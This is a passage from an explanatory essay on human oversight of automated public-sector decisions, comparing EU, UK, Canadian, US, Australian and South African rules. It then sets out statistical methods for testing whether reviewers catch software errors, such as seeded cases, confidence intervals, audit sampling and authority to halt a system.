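- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation;
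- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Some of these abilities depend on features the provider builds in, and others on measures the provider identifies and the deployer puts in place. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

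Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

These Articles explicitly require two of the five things a reviewer needs, authority and competence, and the design rules should provide some of the information. An official could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. It does not require the reviewer's employer to be neutral about the result. It also does not generally require anyone to look at every case, so an agency might assign one well-trained person to oversee 10,000 decisions a week. Making staff aware of bias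 is also a weak safeguard if it only means warning them, because a warning made no visible difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

The Act also leaves out much of the software that has harmed people. Its definition of AI does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. So the Act would probably not cover the income averaging in Robodebt or the rule that gave the payroll register priority over Pell's own figure. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit. The Act's high-risk rules also have an exception for systems that only prepare for an assessment, which may cover a language model that summarises asylum interviews. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, like the risk model that scored Pell.

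Metikoš was writing about a draft of the Act that gave people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final Act reduces the problem he identified by letting someone ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harmed them, even if the decision was not solely automated.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May, the EU institutions agreed to postpone them (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and they formally adopted the change on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as benefits and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agency can therefore use a risk model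 until December 2027 without having to assign a competent overseer under Article 26.

### Britain: fewer limits on full automation

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The new Articles 22A to 22D, listed in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, have applied since February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling.

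This wording is clearer than the EU's, and under it Pell's agency could not rely on an approval that nobody had thought about. But the law now restricts solely automated decisions less. An organisation may generally take significant decisions without a human if it has a lawful reason to use the data and provides certain safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The general prohibition remains only for decisions that rely on sensitive information, such as health data, and it has exceptions.

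The rule for sensitive data could discourage the agency from sparing hospital patients on the list of 3,000 tenants. The new law allows the software to stop payments without looking at hospital records, subject to the ordinary safeguards. If the agency adds a check so that the software can spare patients, the decisions may rely partly on health data and come under the stricter rule. The agency could probably still meet that rule's conditions with proper legal authority, but leaving out the check would be simpler.

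*What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains the older rule. The ICO put the guidance under review when the new Act became law in June 2025. In one example from the guidance, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, but a manager reviews the records and decides to issue a warning, so the decision is not solely automated. The example is sensible but easy, because the manager really does review the records. Officials who have seconds for each case need guidance on when a review is too cursory to count, and the new Act lets ministers make regulations on this.

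### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when a system could do more harm. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, including simple rule-based software. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, where the effects are minor or moderate and usually reversible, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

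This puts people where mistakes would matter most, which is a better use of their time than signing every file. It also gives departments, which fill in the questionnaire themselves, a reason to describe their systems as low-risk. They have to publish the result, so outsiders can at least dispute it. At the higher levels, the requirement for a human decision-maker has the same weakness as the word "solely", because a department could formally meet it with an official who always agrees with the system.

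In the United States, the White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, which sets rules for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding someone to approve the output.

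For these systems, agencies must test the AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and the agency decides whether an output was a "principal" basis for a decision or one factor among several. The memorandum also binds federal agencies but not the states, which run unemployment insurance and decide food-stamp claims, so it would not have applied to Michigan's MiDAS system.

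Suppose that a statistical model had recommended rejecting Pell's claim. The rules differ in what her agency would gain by having an official approve the rejection unread:

| Rule | Software rejects the claim alone | Official approves without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Lawful if legislation authorises it and provides safeguards | Same rules in principle, but Pell may have to expose the rubber-stamping |
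| UK Articles 22A–22D | Generally lawful with safeguards | Same rules, because the involvement is not meaningful |
| Canadian directive | Allowed at the two lower levels | Appears to satisfy the rule at the two higher levels |
| US memorandum | High-impact rules apply | High-impact rules still apply |

The European and Canadian rules give an agency a reason to add a token reviewer where it would otherwise be breaking the law. The information scientist Ben Green has criticised oversight policies more generally for making flawed systems appear safe. The British reform gives agencies less reason to pretend, since they can usually automate openly, but it also makes it easier to remove a reviewer who was doing the job well. The American rule neither encourages token review nor makes it easier to remove a good reviewer, provided agencies are honest about what their decisions are based on.

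### A letter that nobody decided to write

An Australian court has considered whether a decision made without human thought counts as a decision. In 2014, the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer called Pintarich a letter saying that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. An official had entered information into a computer template that produced the letter. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

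In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision usually involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but nobody at the tax office had concluded that Pintarich should be released from the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on.

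The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought this reasoning was out of date, because computers increasingly make complex decisions that once needed a human mind. He also thought that people should be able to rely on what an authority tells them in a formal letter. His objection has force, because an agency that sends letters automatically knows that nobody will think about each one, and the majority's rule lets it use that fact to avoid being bound by a letter it regrets.

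The same rule could sometimes help a citizen, who might argue that an automatic demand for money was not a valid decision either. But Australian statutes often prevent this. In social security law, for instance, a decision made by an approved computer program legally counts as a decision by the head of the department. *Pintarich* matters most where no such provision exists. Once parliament has passed one, the ruling does little to restrict what an agency automates.

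### A grant without a counter

A South African case shows that a court can assess an automated scheme without asking whether a human was involved. The case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, which began during the pandemic and later paid 370 rand (about 20 US dollars) a month to adults with almost no income. People could apply only online. Software compared each application with government databases and checked the applicant's bank account for income above 624 rand a month.

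The checks often counted money as income when it was not. If a neighbour lent an unemployed woman 700 rand for a funeral, the loan could put her over the limit for that month. She had little chance of correcting this on appeal, because the rules did not allow her to submit new evidence.

The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled that several of the regulations were unlawful and unconstitutional. It objected to online-only applications, the reliance on database and bank checks, the broad definition of income and the restrictions on appeals. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026.

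The High Court's approach focuses on whether eligible people can get the grant. Under a "solely automated" test, the government could have tried to defend the scheme by hiring staff to confirm the results. Those staff would not have helped someone without a smartphone, and they would have had to apply the same definition of income. Changing that definition helps everyone it wrongly excluded, including people who never complained. But litigation is slow, and an appeal ordinarily suspends a South African court's order, so the ruling did not help people who could not afford food in January 2025.

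### Whose rights these are

All these rules protect the person affected by the decision or tell an organisation how to run its software. None gives officials a right to refuse. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest, since an overseer must be able to decide not to use a system in a particular situation. This lets an official set aside a machine's output, but it does not address an order from her manager to use it anyway. Article 26 gives the power to suspend a dangerous system to the agency. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, which is different from protecting people who refuse to take part in a breach.

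The AI Act may not apply at all to the official with the list of 3,000 tenants, because the ten-day rule is ordinary software. If she refuses to release the list, she has to rely on employment or civil service law for protection, such as Germany's remonstration procedure. If the software releases the list without her, the GDPR lets each tenant ask for a person to look at the case. But a tenant in hospital would first have to learn that the money had stopped, and the official who handled the request might have no power to depart from the ten-day rule.

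## How to test whether oversight works

Most rules on human involvement describe a reviewer's powers and training, but set no standard for how many mistakes the reviewer should catch. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee public authorities' algorithms. He found that the policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors, which the evidence suggests people do badly. He also found that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can defend doubtful software by pointing to the official who checks it, and both the agency and its supplier can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

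Green would make the institution, not the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. Joan Pell's agency would have to explain why software should recommend who gets a housing allowance. It would also need to run an experiment, such as giving officials 500 old claims with the software's recommendations and counting how many wrong recommendations they correct. If they corrected few, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard.

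Walter (2023) similarly argued in a policy brief on the draft EU AI Act that authorities should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers. The hotline staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the screening tool when its score was wrong, and a tenth of the American bail judges improved on the algorithm they overrode. But these successes depended on the setting and the person, which supports his demand that agencies test their own oversight.

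Another reply is that people in these systems do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, answering for the result, and slowing the process down. An official who catches no errors might still do one of these jobs. However, Crootof and colleagues also want policymakers to specify the job, and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. Once an agency has named the job, it can choose a suitable test. Counting corrected payroll records, for example, will not show whether officials succeed in slowing down harmful programmes.

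Testing before use also has limits. Officials in a two-week trial have not yet approved thousands of correct outputs, so they may be more alert than they will be a year later. Some qualities, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to score against. And if only new software has to pass a test, an agency may keep an older procedure that makes more mistakes. An agency can reduce some of these problems by testing the old procedure too and repeating the test after launch. It is less clear how much public approval would add, since voters may approve a harsh programme. In Australia, though, managers went ahead with Robodebt after a pilot produced alarming results. Going ahead would have been harder if they had first had to publish those results.

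### A hundred overrides in 10,000 cases

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, but it reveals little by itself. Suppose officials override 1% of the software's outputs, or 100 in 10,000. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, this could be a perfect result. If 10% are wrong, it is alarming, because the officials have left at least 900 errors in place. They may also have overridden the wrong cases:

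| Wrong outputs | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 900 |

In the second row, the officials miss 80 errors and introduce 80 new ones.

Comparing officials is more informative, provided the agency assigns cases at random. If officials usually override 2% of outputs, an official with that override rate has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of overriding none of 400 cases (0.98⁴⁰⁰). A manager who finds that an official has overridden none should therefore look at the files. A 2% target would be a mistake, because the official could meet it by overriding eight cases at random.

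The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool from May 2026 for EU institutions, suggests tracking how often people override the system together with the error detection rate. It adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a deficient design, and that the institution should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. A high override rate can therefore be a reason to withdraw the system, even if every override was right.

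### Planting errors on purpose

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, an agency has to know which outputs are wrong. It can add *seeded cases*, test cases that each contain a known error, to reviewers' workloads and count how many of the errors they catch. Airports use the same method when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

At Pell's agency, a specialist could take a closed claim and establish the right answer from the original documents. She would then change one detail, such as making a job that ended in March look current in the payroll data. The software would recommend rejection, and the agency would add the claim to an official's ordinary queue and block the result from reaching a real tenant.

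*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for testing how well AI judges scientific work. It also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to audit, and the same comparison would be useful in a benefits office. If officials catch 20 of 50 seeded errors in their normal work but 45 of 50 when a manager tells them to look for errors, they have the skill and information to find most of them, but probably lack time or have got used to the software being right.

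The test must also include correct outputs, preferably some that look odd. Otherwise an official who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

The EDPS recommends regularly introducing simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, as long as the exercise doesn't harm their performance or affect members of the public. Staff should know that the agency uses simulated cases, but not which ones. If the agency punishes staff for missing these cases, they may start to reject anything unusual, including correct payments to real tenants.

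### Twenty out of fifty

Suppose the officials at Pell's agency catch 20 of 50 seeded errors. That is 40%, but another 50 cases would probably give a somewhat different result. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is Wilson's 95% confidence interval. For *x* errors caught out of *n*, its limits are:

(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96√(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

With *x* = 20 and *n* = 50, the expression under the square root is 12.96, and its root is 3.6. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives about 7.06. The limits are therefore (21.92 − 7.06)/53.84 and (21.92 + 7.06)/53.84, or about 28% and 54%. If the agency repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true detection rate.

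If the agency had told parliament that its reviewers catch 80% of errors, it would have to withdraw the claim. It could not say whether they catch more or less than half. It would need a larger test to find out. If reviewers caught 80 out of 200 errors, the rate would still be 40%, but the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

The agency can also estimate how many errors remain after review. If the software makes 500 errors in 10,000 claims, the reviewers probably leave between 230 and 360 of them in place. This estimate assumes that the seeded errors resemble the real ones. That is the method's main weakness, because a specialist can only plant errors she has thought of. The interval is also too narrow if results vary a lot between officials, because ten officials with five cases each then provide less information than 50 officials with one case each.

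Even if officials correct 40% of errors, the review can do more harm than good if they also override correct outputs. By the error-after-review formula, when 5% of outputs are wrong, officials who correct 40% of the errors must wrongly override fewer than about 2.1% of the correct outputs for the review to do more good than harm. Checking this requires many correct cases. If officials wrongly override none of 150, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%.

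An average can also hide a large difference between types of error. For example, the officials might catch 15 of 25 wrong income figures, but only five of 25 cases in which a language model's summary failed to mention a letter. More training on payroll records would do little to help them notice the missing letters.

The next step is to find out why the officials missed the other 30. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a search for signals. The overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and then be able to act. An official who had no access to the payroll record needs a screen that lets her open it. If she could have opened it but never did, she may need a lower target. If she saw the date in March and still approved the rejection because overrides annoy her manager, the agency has to change how the manager responds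 to overrides. These explanations correspond closely to the five conditions for meaningful review, so the test can show which condition is missing.

Pell's agency could also use seeded cases to help set a workload limit. The EDPS recommends a maximum quota for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions, but gives no numbers. The agency could run the same test at 60, 90 and 120 cases a day and set the limit below the point where detection starts to fall.

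### Deciding without the machine

Like the Dutch regulator, the EDPS suggests periodically testing how staff decide without the system's support. This checks their skills and gives the agency a comparison. Suppose a specialist establishes the right answers to 1,000 claims, and the agency finds that the software alone gets 5% wrong, officials alone get 10% wrong, and officials who see the software's recommendation get 7% wrong. The officials make fewer errors with the software than without it, but still more than the software makes alone. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding standard, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. In this example, that would require a combined error rate below 5%.

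For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends having more than one person review the case independently, recording how often they agree, and having a procedure to settle disagreements. High agreement alone does not show that oversight works, since the reviewers may miss the same errors. Using two reviewers can also diffuse responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers. An agency can test for this by giving the same seeded cases to single reviewers and to pairs.

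### Looking again at what officials approved

Seeded cases test only for errors that somebody has imagined, so to find others an agency has to re-examine a random sample of real decisions, including those in which the official agreed with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of such agreements for rubber-stamping. The sample should include both grants and denials, because an agency that looks only at denials will miss overpayments, which tenants have little reason to report.

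Suppose an agency rejects 1,000 of 10,000 claims and grants the rest. It re-examines 300 rejections and finds 24 wrong (8%), then re-examines 300 grants and finds six wrong (2%). Applying these rates to all 10,000 claims suggests about 80 wrongful rejections and 180 wrongful grants, an overall error rate of 2.6%. Dividing the 30 errors by the 600 files would give 5%, which is too high because the agency deliberately sampled a larger share of rejections than of grants.

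The EDPS gives 10% of all logs as an example of a sampling rate. That may be more than a large agency needs and too little for a small one. An office with 200 decisions a year would re-examine 20 of them. If 2% of its decisions were wrong, the sample would have about a two-thirds chance of including none of the wrong ones.

The people who re-examine the files should open the original documents and should not know what the software or the official decided. Their work also needs checking, as the Home Office's unreliable reviews of its asylum decisions showed.

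Review times can help an agency decide which files to examine, but averages are misleading. An official who approves nine cases in five seconds each and spends ten minutes on the tenth averages 64.5 seconds, almost the same as one who spends a minute on every case. The agency should look at the individual times and compare them with the errors the official caught.

### People who never appeal

Appeals provide information about errors without extra testing, but only from people who complain. Suppose an agency rejects 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100 people, 20 appeal and 15 win. Another 20 people appeal against correct rejections and lose. The agency sees 40 appeals and 15 successes. Dividing the successes by all rejections gives an error rate of 1.5%, while dividing them by appeals gives 37.5%. The true rate is 10%, which the agency can't calculate from the appeal figures.

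Green points out that many people lack the means or the knowledge to seek a review. Tenants in hospital may not know their money has stopped. People who appeal may also have clearer cases or better advice than those who don't. If tenants who read the language poorly appeal half as often as others, the agency will see half as large a share of the errors it makes about them.

Appeals can also fall because the service has got worse. A vaguer rejection notice might have kept Pell from appealing, and the agency would have had one fewer successful appeal to report. To correct for this, the agency could randomly select rejections that were not appealed and review each one as if it had been.

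The reasons for successful appeals may be more useful than their number. If 15 appeals succeed for unrelated reasons, that suggests ordinary casework errors. If 12 of the 15 involve former employers who failed to close a payroll record, the agency should search for everyone else in the same position. Appeals won't reveal a wrong rule if the tribunal applies it too, and Robodebt showed that an agency can lose repeatedly without changing the rule.

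### Authority to stop the whole system

Individual overrides are a poor response to correlated errors. Suppose 100 officials each review 100 decisions, and a faulty update raises the software's error rate from 2% to 12%. Each official now sees about 12 wrong outputs instead of two, and corrects about five. She may attribute the increase to chance. Across the office, 720 people still receive a wrong decision.

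Someone who sees the totals would notice that overrides had risen from about 80 to 480. But if the error came from the payroll register, officials might override nothing, and the only sign might be a rise in rejections. Gaube and colleagues note that some signals appear only in aggregate, so they distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of how the AI performs over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the related point that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

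The person who notices the pattern must also be able to act on it. The EDPS recommends a formal mechanism that lets operators pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. It calls this "stop-the-line" authority, a term from car factories, where workers can stop the assembly line when they see a defect. New Zealand's standard, by contrast, lets the Business Owner keep a faulty process running.

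Halting a system comes close to refusal because it stops a programme for everyone instead of correcting one output. If the official with the list of 3,000 names refuses alone, a colleague can release the list the same afternoon, but if she halts the system, nobody can release the list until someone with the authority to restart the system has considered her reasons. She also acts openly and under a procedure her employer has accepted, which answers part of the democratic objection to officials who quietly delay a policy.

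However, she may not be able to use this authority against the ten-day rule. The software is working as its designers intended, and a manager could say that a harsh policy is not a "systemic issue". The checklist is a voluntary tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, so it gives her no legal right to halt anything. To cover her case, an agency would have to include suspected illegality and serious harm among the grounds for a halt, and let someone who did not order the programme decide whether to restart it.

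A halt can also hurt people. If the same software pays the allowance to 9,000 tenants and wrongly rejects a few hundred, switching it off could leave the 9,000 without money for rent. The agency should design the system so that staff can stop rejections and suspensions while payments continue. It can then rehearse a halt by simulating a fault and recording how long staff take to notice the fault, who stops the system and whether payments still go out. After a real halt, the agency should check what happened to the person who ordered it.

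### What testing costs and who publishes the results

Re-examining 600 decisions at half an hour each takes 300 hours, or 40 working days of 7.5 hours. A specialist might need another week to prepare fifty seeded cases. Adding a second independent reviewer takes far more time, because she doubles the work on every case she covers. The agency would also have to repeat some of the tests to follow the EDPS's recommendation to re-evaluate oversight whenever the system changes.

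Testing can also show how much human review a system needs, which can't be judged from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. In an office with 10,000 cases, the first system would require 960 more reviews. The systems were AI agents, and a benefits office would need much higher reliability, but an agency that measured only accuracy before buying would have missed this difference.

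Some authorities' error rates are public. The USDA announces one for food stamps every year, and the British inspector's report included the Home Office's scores for asylum decisions. Both measure finished decisions and do not show how many of a machine's errors officials caught. The Home Office's pilot of its asylum summaries does not show this either. It is unclear which agencies test their reviewers with seeded cases, or whether any publish the results.

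Caputo notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. He proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a reason to pay for tests and disclose them. But an agency that designs its own test could plant only errors that its officials are sure to notice, so a court would also need to know who chose the errors.
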